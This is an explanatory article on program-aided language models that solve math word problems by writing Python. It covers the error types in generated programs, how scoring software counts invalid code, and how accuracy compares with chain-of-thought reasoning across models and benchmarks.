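# Program-aided language models: solving math word problems by writing Python, and how code validity affects accuracy

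## How a language model answers a word problem by writing a program

A program-aided language model answers a question by writing a short computer program, which an interpreter then runs to get the answer. A language model is a neural network that produces text one small piece at a time, like the ones behind chatbots. An interpreter is software that carries out instructions in a programming language, here nearly always Python. Researchers have tested the method mostly on school math word problems, which describe a situation in a few sentences and ask for a number. *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022) gave the method its name, and PAL is still the common shorthand for it.

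PAL has the model write code because language models of the time were unreliable at arithmetic. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) found in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* that their models often made arithmetic errors, and that larger models made fewer but still made some. A Python interpreter does arithmetic reliably but cannot turn a word problem into a calculation, so in PAL the model writes the program and the interpreter runs it. The model now has to analyze the problem correctly and also write code that runs, so a wrong answer can come from a failure at either.

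### One problem, answered two ways

Olivia has $23 and buys five bagels at $3 each. How much money does she have left? In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) used this problem and seven others, with answers written by hand, to show a model how to solve word problems in steps. In their method, called chain of thought, the model writes its reasoning in ordinary language and does the arithmetic as it goes. Gao and colleagues rewrote the answer to the same problem as a program. The table shows the written answer, slightly reworded, beside the Python.

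| Step | Chain of thought | PAL program |
|---|---|---|
| Money at the start | Olivia starts with 23 dollars. | `money_initial = 23` |
| Number of bagels | She buys 5 bagels | `bagels = 5` |
| Price of one | at 3 dollars each. | `bagel_cost = 3` |
| Money spent | 5 × 3 = 15 dollars. | `money_spent = bagels * bagel_cost` |
| Money left | 23 − 15 = 8 dollars. | `money_left = money_initial - money_spent` |
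| Answer | The answer is 8. | `print(money_left)` |

The interpreter runs the right-hand column from top to bottom. The first three lines store numbers in named variables. The fourth multiplies 5 by 3 and stores 15, the fifth subtracts 15 from 23, and the last prints 8. Neither 15 nor 8 appears in the program, whereas in the written answer the model had to generate both numbers itself, by the same process it uses to generate words.

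### What goes into the prompt

Gao and colleagues got a model to write such programs by putting examples in the prompt, the text a model receives before it starts to write. They did not train the model to do this. In *Reasoning with Large Language Models, a Survey*, Plaat, Wong and colleagues (2024) call a prompt few-shot if it contains a few solved examples and zero-shot if it contains only instructions. Neither kind of prompt changes the model.

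The PAL prompt for math contains eight solved problems, the same ones Wei and colleagues used. Each question is written as a Python comment, a line starting with # that Python ignores, and its program follows. The new question comes after the eighth program, and the model continues the pattern by writing a program for it. A Python interpreter then runs the program, and the printed output is the answer. In a variant, the program is a function called `solution()` that returns the result.

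A chain-of-thought prompt is a series of triples (x, t, y) followed by the new question, where x is a question, t is the reasoning and y is the final answer. A PAL prompt replaces the triples with pairs (x, t), where t may mix code with ordinary language. Gao and colleagues left out y because the interpreter computes it.

They also chose meaningful variable names. Python would run the bagel program equally well with the names a, b and c, but a name like `bagel_cost` ties the number to something in the story, and the model's accuracy fell when they removed such names. For some other tasks they added plain English comments between the lines of code, but they left these out for math problems because they brought no further gain. They ran each program once, after the model finished writing it, but note that one could also run it in pieces and feed the results back to the model.

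Researchers usually compare this method with others on GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems that Cobbe and colleagues released in 2021. People wrote the problems, each of which takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and 1,319 of them make up the test set. Gao and colleagues made GSM-Hard from that test set by replacing one number in each problem with a much larger one, which makes the arithmetic harder but keeps the story the same.

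### What the interpreter can and cannot take over

The model finds the quantities in the story, works out how they relate and writes both down as code, which the interpreter runs to do the arithmetic. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2022) proposed nearly the same method at the same time in *Program of Thoughts Prompting*, and they use a calculation to show why this division helps. If a model gets each addition right nine times out of ten, its chance of getting fifty in a row right is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. A Python loop does the fifty additions in a few lines, and the model has to get only those lines right.

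There is also evidence that models of that generation were much better at writing programs than at working out what programs do. In *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models*, Austin, Odena and colleagues (2021) gave models short Python programs and asked for the output on a particular input. Accuracy never passed 29 percent, whatever else the prompt contained. But their largest model, given 80 tries at each task, wrote a working program for almost 60 percent of basic programming exercises.

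Arithmetic mistakes cause only some wrong answers. Wei and colleagues read 50 wrong chain-of-thought answers to GSM8K problems from LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). In 46 percent of them, the reasoning was almost right except for a calculator error, a mixed-up symbol or one missing step. The other 54 percent had major errors of understanding or coherence. An interpreter fixes only the calculator errors, so it could have corrected fewer than half of these wrong answers, and probably a good deal fewer.

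PAL leaves the model only the task of breaking the problem into executable steps, as the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes. This task requires both reasoning about the problem and writing code. When Gao and colleagues tried PAL on an older model that was weak at code, it did worse writing programs than reasoning in words.

### Formalization errors and execution errors

Suppose the model takes $3 to be the price of all five bagels together:

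```python
money_initial = 23
price_of_all_bagels = 3
money_left = money_initial - price_of_all_bagels
print(money_left)
```

This prints 20. As code there is nothing wrong with it, and the subtraction is correct. The mistake lies in the reading of the problem, and a program that runs but computes the wrong thing for this sort of reason contains a formalization error. Now suppose the model reads the problem perfectly and gets one name wrong:

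```python
money_initial = 23
bagels = 5
bagel_cost = 3
money_spent = bagel * bagel_cost
money_left = money_initial - money_spent
print(money_left)
```

The interpreter stops at the fourth line because `bagel` is undefined, and prints an error message instead of a number. This is an execution error. Other execution errors include a missing bracket, which prevents the program from starting, and an infinite loop, which a time limit has to stop.

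People make the same mistake. In the appendix of example programs by Chen and colleagues, one program about the fabric in a robe defines `bolts_of_blue_fiber` but then uses `num_of_blue_fiber`, and another defines `numb_of_chickens` but uses `num_of_chickens`. Neither program would run as printed, although the math in both is right.

Formalization errors are harder to spot because the output looks like any other answer. In one GSM8K problem, Josh buys a house for $80,000 and spends $50,000 on repairs, which raise its value by 150 percent. Chen and colleagues' program applies the increase to the purchase price, which makes the house worth $200,000 and the profit $70,000. Applying it to the full $130,000 would give a profit of $195,000. Both programs run without errors, so running them does not show which is correct.

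Chen and colleagues split such mistakes further when they examined 198 failures on TAT-QA, a set of questions about financial tables and text. In 47 percent the program assigned the wrong value to a variable, in 33 percent the values were right but the calculation was wrong, and in 15 percent both were wrong. They judged the answer to be correct in the remaining 5 percent. These proportions would probably differ on grade-school problems, where the right values are easier to find than in a financial table.

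A mistake in the math, and not just in the code, can make a program fail when it runs. In another of Chen and colleagues' examples, bad weather cuts the average speed of a 600 km flight by 200 km/h and adds half an hour to the trip. The task is to find how long the flight was meant to take. Their program sets up an equation, requires the duration to be positive, and uses an equation solver to find the answer, one hour. If the model had written plus 200 instead of minus 200, the equation would have no positive solution, and the program would have no answer to return.

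Gao and colleagues call PAL's final answer guaranteed, provided that the steps in the program are right. The guarantee therefore depends on the program being a correct translation of the problem, which nothing in the basic procedure checks. Python also introduces tiny rounding errors in decimal fractions, and Chen and colleagues round each result before comparing it with the reference answer.

A correct answer does not guarantee that the program is correct. In an example from Chen and colleagues, Kylar buys 16 glasses at $5, with every second glass at 60 percent of the price. The right program alternates between $5 and $3, starting with $5, for a total of $64. A program that started with $3 would discount the wrong glasses but still print 64, because 16 is an even number. Such luck seems to be uncommon. Wei and colleagues found that two of 50 correct chain-of-thought answers had been reached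 by coincidence.

### From formulas to Python

Researchers were treating word problems as programs before PAL. Ling, Yogatama and colleagues (2017), in *Program Induction by Rationale Generation*, described solving an algebra problem as executing a series of arithmetic operations, which they called a program. Learning such programs from questions and answers alone proved too hard, so they collected 100,000 problems with written explanations and trained a model to produce the explanation and then the answer. Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019), in *MathQA*, made the programs explicit by designing a small language of operations and annotating the problems with it. In that style, the bagel problem would be written roughly as `multiply(n1,n2) | subtract(n0,#0)`, where n0, n1 and n2 are the numbers in the question and #0 is the result of the first operation.

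Austin and colleagues translated MathQA into Python in 2021, keeping 23,914 problems after discarding the 45 percent whose code did not produce the stated answer. With four examples in the prompt, their 137-billion-parameter model solved 33.4 percent of the Python test problems, and further training on the dataset raised that to 81.2 percent. The scoring was lenient, since a problem counted as solved if any of the model's sampled programs gave the right answer. The task was also a little easier than PAL's in one respect, because the prompt listed the numbers from the question, already labeled n0, n1 and so on, and the model did not have to extract them from the text. The programs continued with names like t0 and t1, so the model had no descriptive names to help it keep track of what each quantity meant.

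Gao and colleagues mention that Chowdhery and colleagues, who built Google's PaLM model, had tried generating Python for GSM8K earlier in 2022 and got lower accuracy than the same model reached with chain of thought. Cobbe and colleagues had trained their models to write out solutions and call a calculator only for individual calculations.

PAL and Program of Thoughts appeared within weeks of each other in November 2022, and surveys tend to treat them as one method. *Neuro-Symbolic Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a single pipeline for both, from natural language to code to execution. *Agentic Tool Use in Large Language Models* (2026) names both as the starting points of a family of methods since extended to robot control and questions about images.

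Program of Thoughts also has the model write Python in small steps with descriptive names. Chen and colleagues found that models were much less accurate when asked for one big equation in x. The programs can use SymPy, a Python library that solves equations symbolically, so the model can write down the equations for an unknown without working out how to solve them. Chen and colleagues blocked all other imports, since generated code could in principle delete files.

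They also built a zero-shot version, in which the prompt contains an instruction but no examples. With this version, the model sometimes wrote its reasoning as comments and neglected the code. They slightly lowered the probability of the # sign, which made comments rarer and improved accuracy considerably. For some multiple-choice algebra questions, they added a second step in ordinary language. For example, if a program finds that two trains meet after 2.05 hours but the answer must be a clock time, the model receives the 2.05 and works out the rest in words.

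Gao and colleagues point to two other differences. They tested PAL on math and on symbolic and algorithmic puzzles, such as counting the vegetables in a list of household objects, whereas Chen and colleagues tested only word problems and financial questions. The two groups also chose the examples in their prompts differently. Chen and colleagues wrote 10 to 20 examples for a dataset and used a small validation set to pick the best four to eight. Gao and colleagues reused examples from earlier work where they existed, and gave the same ones to PAL and chain of thought so that the choice of examples could not explain a difference in score.

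## How invalid code is counted, and what the count leaves out

A program that crashes lowers a model's accuracy as much as one that runs but gives a wrong answer because the model misread the problem. To tell these failures apart, researchers measure the invalid-code rate, which is the share of problems for which the model produced no valid program. This rate depends on what counts as valid and on many small decisions in the software that scores the programs.

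### From the model's output to a score

Scoring software limits how much text a model may write, which can cut a program off before it is finished. The *bigcode-evaluation-harness* (Ben Allal, Muennighoff and colleagues, 2022) is a scoring tool from BigCode, an open research project on code models. Its default limit is 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), including the prompt. The PAL prompt alone takes about 1,500 tokens, so the documentation recommends a limit of 2,048 for GSM8K and GSM-Hard. *run_gsm8k.py*, a scoring script for Program of Thoughts, ends each program after 256 tokens or at the first blank line, so a blank line between the variables and the calculation cuts off the calculation. The software that Gao and colleagues published stops only at two blank lines in a row.

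The software then has to separate the code from any prose around it. For coding tasks, inclusionAI's *AReaL*, a toolkit for training reasoning models, looks for marked code blocks, skips any shorter than 20 characters and keeps the last one that remains. The program `print(23 - 5 * 3)` correctly solves the bagel problem, but this rule would discard it because it is only 17 characters long. An optional setting also skips blocks with syntax errors. A syntax error in the model's final block may then never show up, because the software uses an earlier block without one.

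Next, an interpreter runs the program, preferably in a sandbox, which isolates it so that faulty or malicious code can do no damage. The BigCode harness runs generated code only if the user enables this, and it includes a container to run the code in. Microsoft's *python_executor.py*, which DeepSeek also used to score its DeepSeek-Coder models, rejects any program containing `input(` or `os.system(`, because `input(` would wait for someone to type and `os.system(` could run commands on the computer. This rule also rejects programs that contain a harmless function named `read_input()`. If the run fails, the executor returns an empty answer and the last line of the error message.

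The default time limit is 5 seconds in Microsoft's executor and 20 in *python_interpreter* from Lagent, a toolkit for building AI agents. Most grade-school programs finish in a tiny fraction of a second, but loops can run too long. One example in *run_gsm8k.py* has a lemon tree that costs $90 to plant and earns $7.50 a year after expenses. The program subtracts each year's earnings until the cost is paid off. If a model misread the story so that the tree lost money every year, the loop would run forever, and a formalization error would show up as a timeout. A correct program can also time out if the numbers are large. A tree costing $450 million would take 60 million passes through the loop, which could well take between 5 and 20 seconds.

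After a program finishes, the software still has to find the answer. Microsoft's executor can take the last line of printed output, a variable with an agreed name, the value of an expression such as `solution()`, or the value of the program's last line. Gao and colleagues' software evaluates an expression, and they tell users to choose one that matches the prompt. If the prompt leads the model to print its answer but the software evaluates `solution()`, every program fails, even those that print the correct answer.

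A program that calculates the answer but never returns or prints it may or may not count as a failure, depending on how the executor collects the answer. A Python function with no `return` line returns `None`. If Microsoft's executor evaluates `solution()` and gets `None`, it logs the run as "Done". If it collects printed output instead and there is none, it logs an error. The model gets no credit in either case, but only the error would add to a count of failed programs.

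Finally, the software compares the answer with the reference, allowing some difference for rounding. The size of this allowance matters a great deal on GSM-Hard, where the reference answers run from about minus 9.8 billion to 9.3 trillion in the copy in Bud Ecosystem's *Bud Eval Datasets*. In a comment in their comparison code, inclusionAI's programmers note that a relative tolerance, which grows with the size of the answer, has a "significant impact" on GSM-Hard results.

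A relative error tolerance can accept a wrong answer when the numbers are large. In one GSM-Hard problem, Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs a day. She eats three, bakes with 4,933,828 and sells the rest at $2 each, so her daily income is −$9,867,630. A program that leaves out the three eggs she eats gives −$9,867,624. With a tolerance of one part in ten thousand, any answer within about $987 of the reference would pass, including this one. In the original GSM8K problem she bakes with four eggs, so the right answer is $18 and the same mistake gives $24, which would be marked wrong.

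### One problem, five outputs

Suppose a model answers the bagel problem five times, each time with a function called `solution()`. One program has a line indented too far, which is a syntax error in Python. One uses `bagel` instead of `bagels`. One does the calculation but has no `return` line, one returns 20, and one returns the right answer, 8. For the arithmetic, each output counts as the answer to a separate problem.

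| Output | Parses | Runs to the end | Returns an answer | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Line indented too far | no | no | no | no |
| Undefined name | yes | no | no | no |
| No `return` line | yes | yes | no | no |
| Returns 20 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Returns 8 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| **Invalid-code rate, if this is the test** | 1/5 | 2/5 | 3/5 | |
| **Accuracy on valid programs** | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/2 | |

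Accuracy on these five outputs is 1/5 under every definition of valid code. But a paper that counts any code that parses as valid could report 20 percent invalid code, while a paper with a stricter definition could report 60 percent. The model would seem to write good code and struggle with math in the first paper, and the reverse in the second. From here on, a valid program is one that runs to the end and returns a usable answer, right or wrong, which is the strictest of these definitions.

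### What perfect validity could add

Let N be the number of problems, V the number with a valid program and C the number with a correct answer. As long as every correct answer comes from a valid program,

accuracy = C/N = (V/N) × (C/V) = (1 − invalid-code rate) × accuracy on valid programs.

The five outputs give (1 − 3/5) × 1/2 = 1/5, and the looser definitions also give 1/5. If no program is valid, V is zero and accuracy on valid programs is undefined.

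The same equation limits how much accuracy could rise if every program were valid. Let r be the invalid-code rate, q the accuracy on valid programs, and q′ the accuracy the model would reach on the failed problems if its programs there were valid. Perfect validity would add r × q′ to accuracy, a gain of at most r because q′ cannot exceed 1. If the failed problems are as hard as the others, q′ equals q and accuracy rises to q. For example, a model with 10 percent invalid code and 60 percent accuracy on valid programs has an overall accuracy of 54 percent. Perfect validity could raise that to 60 percent if the failed problems are as hard as the others, and to 64 percent at most.

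Problems for which the model writes invalid code may well be harder than the others. A long problem needs a long program, which leaves more room for both coding errors and misreadings. A model that has misunderstood the problem may also use a quantity it never defined. The program then crashes because of a mistake about the math, and defining the missing name would not correct that mistake.

Suppose half the problems are short and half are long. On the short ones, 5 percent of programs are invalid, and 90 percent of the valid ones are right. On the long ones, 25 percent are invalid, and 50 percent of the valid ones are right. Overall, 15 percent of programs are invalid and about 72 percent of the valid ones are right, which suggests that making every program valid would raise accuracy by 10.9 points. But if the repaired programs were right as often as valid programs for problems of the same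 length, the gain would be 8.5 points, because most of the invalid programs are for long problems, where only half the valid ones are right.

Fixing invalid programs can also raise accuracy by the full invalid-code rate, the most the equation allows. The prompt in *run_gsm8k.py* has nine example programs, and two of them, the robe and chicken programs, crash because of their mistyped names. Six of the seven that run give the right answer. The lemon tree program returns 12, but the tree only breaks even after 12 years and first makes a profit in year 13. Scored like a model's output, the nine examples have an invalid-code rate of 2/9, accuracy on valid programs of 6/7 and overall accuracy of 6/9. Correcting the two names makes both programs right, which would raise accuracy by 2/9. The typing mistakes had nothing to do with how hard the problems were. When a model's programs fail, someone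 has to repair or read them to find out whether fixing the code would give the right answers.

### Repairs, discarded programs and fallback answers

Researchers sometimes repair or remove failed programs before scoring, and each choice changes the figures. The table shows the results of some common choices for the same five outputs.

| Treatment | Invalid-code rate | Accuracy | Accuracy on valid programs |
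|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3/5 | 1/5 | 1/2 |
| Repair the indentation | 2/5 | 2/5 | 2/3 |
| Discard programs that do not parse | 2/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Use a written answer when the program fails, and two of the three are right | 3/5 | 3/5 | 1/2 |

Repairing the indentation doubles accuracy here because the repaired program happens to be correct. Whether it should count depends on the purpose of the test, since someone who wants to use the model would repair the program, but someone measuring its coding skill might not. Discarding the program instead raises accuracy from 1/5 to 1/4, although the model has solved no more problems. At least one study that inspects generated programs discards those that do not parse, so its figures describe only the remaining programs.

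The equation above doesn't hold when the system falls back to a written answer after invalid code, because a correct answer can then come without a valid program. Dividing the accuracy of 3/5 by the valid share of 2/5 would give the valid programs an impossible accuracy of 150 percent. The correct equation adds a second term, the invalid-code rate multiplied by the accuracy of the written answers on the failed problems.

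Asking the model for many programs also hides failures. *run_gsm8k.py* can generate 40 programs for each problem and choose the most common answer. It drops programs that give no answer before the vote, so a problem counts as a code failure only if all 40 fail. A model whose programs crash a third of the time could have almost no such problems. The script prints only accuracy, but it saves every program with the winning answer, so anyone with the file could rerun the programs and count the failures. The zero-shot version, *run_gsm8k_zs.py*, counts each problem toward accuracy before saving it, and leaves it out of the file if the record cannot be written, so a failure rate calculated from that file could be slightly off.

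### What published results report

CoinMath, which studies training data for models that solve math problems in code, reports a valid-code rate, while work on merging separately trained math and coding skills gives raw counts. Raw counts are hard to compare without the number of problems, since 50 failures are 3.8 percent of the GSM8K test set but 10 percent of a sample of 500. Many other papers report only accuracy. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in their survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, that metrics based only on outcomes often fail to show what went wrong.

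*Name of the Stack v2* (Lozhkov, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced the StarCoder2 models and tested 13 code models on GSM8K with PAL. Each model saw eight examples and wrote one program per problem by greedy decoding, which takes the most likely token at every step. *L2CEval* (Ni, Yin and colleagues, 2024) also used eight examples and greedy decoding. Neither paper reported how many programs failed. The table shows accuracy in percent, and the number in each model's name is its size in billions of parameters.

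| Model | Lozhkov and colleagues | Ni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder2-15B | 65.1 | |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 58.7 | |
| CodeLlama-34B | 54.2 | 43.6 |
| DeepSeekCoder-6.7B | 41.9 | |
| StarCoder2-7B | 40.4 | |
| StableCode-3B | 39.7 | |
| CodeLlama-13B | 38.1 | 30.7 |
| StarCoder2-3B | 27.7 | |
| CodeLlama-7B | 27.0 | 25.5 |
| StarCoderBase-15B | 21.5 | |
| StarCoderBase-7B | 14.9 | |
| DeepSeekCoder-1.3B | 12.6 | |
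| StarCoderBase-3B | 8.0 | |

The two scores for CodeLlama-34B differ by more than 10 points. Chance is unlikely to explain this, since it would rarely produce a gap of more than about four points with well over a thousand problems on each side. The choice of examples probably does not explain it either. When Ni and colleagues varied the examples over three runs, the GSM8K scores of the five models they tried had standard deviations of 1.2 points or less. They used a separate set of 1,495 GSM8K problems, which may have been harder, and their prompts and scoring software may also have differed. If both groups had published invalid-code rates, readers could more easily tell whether CodeLlama-34B lost those points to failed programs or to wrong calculations.

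The same gap in reporting makes it hard to explain why StarCoder2-15B beat DeepSeekCoder-33B, a model more than twice its size, on the math problems. Lozhkov and colleagues found that the larger model scored higher on 1,000 data science tasks in Python, with 40.2 percent to StarCoder2-15B's 33.8. This suggests, though only indirectly, that StarCoder2-15B's advantage came from better math rather than cleaner code. Lozhkov and colleagues did examine failed code elsewhere in the same report. When StarCoder2-15B did badly at fixing bugs in C++, they found that a third of its programs were incomplete.

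In L2CEval, Ni and colleagues tested 56 models from 13 organizations on seven tasks that turn ordinary language into code, including database queries, general Python programming, and two sets of math word problems, GSM8K and the simpler SVAMP. Model size mattered much more in math than in the other tasks. SantaCoder, with 1.1 billion parameters, solved 26.2 percent of a set of basic Python exercises but only 2.8 percent of the GSM8K problems, while CodeLlama-34B solved 45.6 percent of the exercises and 43.6 percent of the GSM8K problems. Since programs for word problems are mostly a few lines of arithmetic, Ni and colleagues suggest that small models are held back by planning and reasoning.

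Ni and colleagues also found that models trained on more code did better at both math and programming. CodeLlama is LLaMA-2 with further training on code, which raised the 13-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy from 26.1 to 30.7 percent. They take this as a sign that learning code improves reasoning in general. The gain could also have come from CodeLlama writing fewer programs that crashed, and accuracy alone is consistent with both explanations.

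Some of the lowest scores had little to do with math. Without examples in the prompt, most of the models that Ni and colleagues compared scored zero on GSM8K. The outputs showed that the models had not ended their programs with the required line, `answer = x`. The instruction-trained version of CodeLlama-34B scored 52.8 percent with eight examples and 5.8 percent with none, probably for the same reason. These failures are unrelated to a problem's difficulty, so making every program valid would raise such a model's score a lot. SantaCoder's score of 0.0 percent on 1,992 SVAMP problems looks like another case, since Pythia, a weaker model of about the same size, scored 9.3 percent.

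Ni and colleagues also sorted errors by hand for four of the stronger models, using a fixed set of 100 examples from GSM8K and the basic Python exercises. On GSM8K, the two weaker models of the four, StarCoder and code-cushman, left out steps or added unnecessary ones about as often as GPT-4 and code-davinci, but they got more intermediate steps wrong and wrote more programs that would not run. So reasoning was not the only thing limiting the weaker models, even with programs this simple. The hand check also covered programs that reached the right answer by luck. These made up a noticeable share of the answers counted as correct for one set of database queries but not for the other tasks, so a correct answer to a word problem usually meant a correct program.

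## Prompting experiments: programs against written-out reasoning

To test whether programs help, Gao and colleagues gave Codex both the PAL prompt and the matching chain-of-thought prompt. OpenAI trained Codex on code as well as ordinary text, and in this test it wrote one answer per problem by greedy decoding. On GSM8K it solved 72.0 percent of the problems with PAL and 65.6 percent with chain of thought, a difference of about 84 problems out of 1,319. When it had to answer without writing any steps, it solved 19.7 percent.

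The PAL and chain-of-thought figures are averages over three runs, which differed only in the order of the examples. The order hardly affected PAL, whose scores had a standard deviation of 0.16 points. Chain of thought varied more, with a standard deviation of 1.10 points, but this is still small compared with the 6.4-point gap between the two methods.

The table adds other problem sets and Chen and colleagues' Codex results with Program of Thoughts. AddSub contains addition and subtraction problems, and MultiArith contains problems that take several steps. AQuA is the algebra collection by Ling and colleagues, TabMWP combines word problems with tables, and FinQA contains questions about financial reports. All scores are percentages.

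| Problem set | Chain of thought (Gao and colleagues) | PAL | Chain of thought (Chen and colleagues) | Program of Thoughts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 65.6 | 72.0 | 63.1 | 71.6 |
| SVAMP | 74.8 | 79.4 | 76.4 | 85.2 |
| AddSub | 86.0 | 92.5 | | |
| MultiArith | 95.9 | 99.2 | | |
| AQuA | | | 45.3 | 54.1 |
| TabMWP | | | 65.2 | 73.2 |
| FinQA | | | 40.4 | 64.5 |

Programs were more accurate on every set, but some of the gains are less impressive than they look. On AddSub, Codex solved 90.9 percent of the problems when it answered directly. PAL improved on that by less than two points, and chain of thought was less accurate than answering directly. On SVAMP, Program of Thoughts scored 5.8 points higher than PAL with the same model, which is more than PAL's gain over chain of thought. Chen and colleagues tuned their choice of examples for Program of Thoughts on a validation set, which may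 account for part of its advantage.

Chen and colleagues found their biggest gain on FinQA, where the numbers often run into the millions. They attributed this mainly to calculation errors in the written answers, even though they accepted any written answer within 0.1 percent of the reference. The gap was wider still on GSM-Hard, which also has large numbers.

PAL's lead over chain of thought on GSM8K shrank when Gao and colleagues had Codex write 40 programs per problem and took the most common answer. PAL then reached 80.4 percent, against 78.0 for chain of thought with 40 samples. A difference of 2.4 points on 1,319 problems could be due to chance, and the 78.0 comes from earlier work by other researchers, whose settings may have differed. Voting raised chain of thought by about 12 points and PAL by about 8. Chain of thought made more arithmetic slips, which tend to give a different wrong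 number each time, so the same wrong answer rarely becomes the most common one.

### What each part of the method contributes

Gao and colleagues changed one part of PAL at a time to find out where the gain came from. The table lists their GSM8K results from lowest to highest.

| Version | Breaks the problem into steps | Words tie the steps to the story | Interpreter does the arithmetic | Accuracy (%) |
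|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | no | no | no | 19.7 |
| Program, but the model works out the result | yes | yes | no | 23.2 |
| One-line program | no | no | yes | 47.8 |
| Single letters as variable names | yes | no | yes | 59.0 |
| Chain of thought | yes | yes | no | 65.6 |
| Single letters, with comments | yes | yes | yes | 69.0 |
| PAL | yes | yes | yes | 72.0 |

"PAL: Program-aided Language Models" tested how much the interpreter contributes by having Codex write the program as usual and then state the answer itself. Accuracy fell to 23.2 percent, barely above answering with no steps, and the paper concluded that most of PAL's benefit comes from running the code. But the result is also far below the 65.6 percent for chain of thought, where the model does its own arithmetic too. The likely reason is that a program has no intermediate results for the model to build on, as a written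 solution does, so the model has to do the whole calculation at once when it states the answer.

*Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (2026) compares code with reasoning in words on 40 algorithmic tasks. Running the code gave accuracy 31.6 points higher than reasoning in words. When the model wrote the code and then simulated it in its own output, the gain over words was only 0.15 points. In that experiment, practically all of the benefit came from executing the code.

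PAL also loses accuracy when the model has to write the whole program as a single expression, such as `return 5 + 2 + 2` for a child who has five toys and gets two more from each parent. In Gao and colleagues' table, these one-line programs score 47.8 percent and direct answers 19.7, although the text describes one-line PAL as falling to the level of direct answering. The interpreter still does all the arithmetic, so the 24-point drop from full PAL comes from setting up the whole problem at once. Chen and colleagues found a drop of nearly the same size on GSM8K, from 71.6 to 45.8 percent, when they asked for a single equation. On SVAMP, whose problems need fewer steps, accuracy fell only from 85.2 to 81.9 percent.

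Replacing variable names like `bagel_cost` with single letters lowered PAL's accuracy from 71.8 percent to 59.0 in this experiment, below chain of thought's 63.1. Adding comments such as "price of each bagel" raised it to 69.0, so most of the loss came from the missing words rather than the letters themselves. Chen and colleagues got 60.2 percent in their version of the variable-name test.

Single-letter variable names could also change the kind of mistake a model makes. Getting a long name wrong usually crashes the program, but if the model writes `b` instead of `c`, both variables probably exist and the program runs with the wrong number. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from formalization errors that a count of invalid programs would miss, but neither group published such a count.

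Chen and colleagues also report results for chain of thought with a calculator that recomputes the equations in the written answer. This raised Codex from 63.1 to 65.4 percent on GSM8K, about a quarter of the gain from Program of Thoughts. They explain that the procedure is rigid and misses many calculations, so the 2.3-point gain probably understates the accuracy lost to arithmetic errors. Their breakdown of AQuA by problem type suggests that programs do more than prevent arithmetic errors. Program of Thoughts gained most on equations, repeated calculations, symbolic problems and counting combinations, where Python can solve the equation or run the loop for the model. It did about as well as chain of thought on plain arithmetic, probability and geometry.

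### Coding ability as a threshold

Codex was unusually good at code for its time. Gao and colleagues also tried PAL on three versions of text-davinci, a series of OpenAI models made mainly for ordinary language, and the results varied by version.

| Model | Chain of thought (%) | PAL (%) | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| text-davinci-001 | 26.5 | 8.6 | −17.9 |
| text-davinci-002 | 46.9 | 65.8 | +18.9 |
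| text-davinci-003 | 65.3 | 69.8 | +4.5 |

Gao and colleagues interpret this as a threshold. A model that is weak at code does better with chain of thought, but PAL is more accurate once the model codes well enough. From version 001 to 002, chain of thought improved by about 20 points and PAL by 57. Better math would have helped both methods, so much of PAL's extra improvement presumably came from better code. Between 002 and 003, chain of thought gained another 18 points and PAL only 4, so PAL's advantage does not keep growing with ability. Once most programs run, the remaining errors come largely from misunderstanding the problem, which PAL cannot correct.

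CodeGen, a code model with 16 billion parameters, did badly on word problems, much like SantaCoder. With Program of Thoughts it solved at most 12.7 percent of GSM8K, while Codex solved 71.6 percent. On the easier SVAMP problems CodeGen reached 41.1 percent. Chen and colleagues suspect that it was too small and had too little training.

Gao and colleagues give no invalid-code rates, so the text-davinci comparison cannot show whether text-davinci-001 failed at writing valid Python or at setting up problems in it. If its valid programs were right as often as its written answers, 26.5 percent of the time, then its 8.6 percent accuracy with programs would mean that about 68 percent of them were invalid. If instead every program ran, only 8.6 percent were right, and the model was much worse at setting up a problem in Python than in English. Better syntax would raise accuracy only in the first case.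 Three models are also too few to locate a threshold in coding ability, and they differ in other ways.

### Comparisons on newer models

Codex and the text-davinci models date from 2022. In Chen and colleagues' 2023 tests, GPT-4 still did better with programs on GSM8K, solving 97.2 percent of problems against 92.0 percent with chain of thought. On SVAMP the results were nearly the same, at 97.4 percent with programs and 97.0 percent with chain of thought. Written reasoning has improved greatly since 2022, so an interpreter has fewer arithmetic mistakes to prevent. In several recent comparisons, written reasoning did better than programs.

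The survey *Code to Think, Think to Code* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5 scored 82.1 percent on GSM8K with chain of thought and 80.6 percent with PAL. The gap is larger on MATH, a set of high-school competition problems. Without examples in the prompt, GPT-4o-mini solved 50.6 percent of them by reasoning in words and 36.6 percent by writing programs, while Llama-3.1-8B solved 18.3 and 11.7 percent.

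Saparkhan, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples*, ran a comparison similar in design to Gao and colleagues' original. They used the same example questions in both prompts and took each model's single most likely answer. GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-R1 each answered 500 problems from each of five sets. The table shows the five models' average accuracy.

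| Problem set | Chain of thought (%) | Program (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.2 | 91.8 |
| SVAMP | 93.0 | 93.2 |
| TabMWP | 87.1 | 81.6 |
| FinQA | 68.0 | 70.0 |
| MATH | 66.0 | 55.8 |

Averaged over the sets, all five models did better reasoning in words than writing programs, including Qwen3-Coder, which specializes in code. MATH accounts for about two thirds of the overall gap. Saparkhan and colleagues do not report how many programs failed, so the reason is uncertain. MATH's competition problems may be harder to express as short programs, and their answers are often exact expressions, such as fractions and roots. If a program prints 0.333 and the answer is 1/3, strict scoring may mark it wrong.

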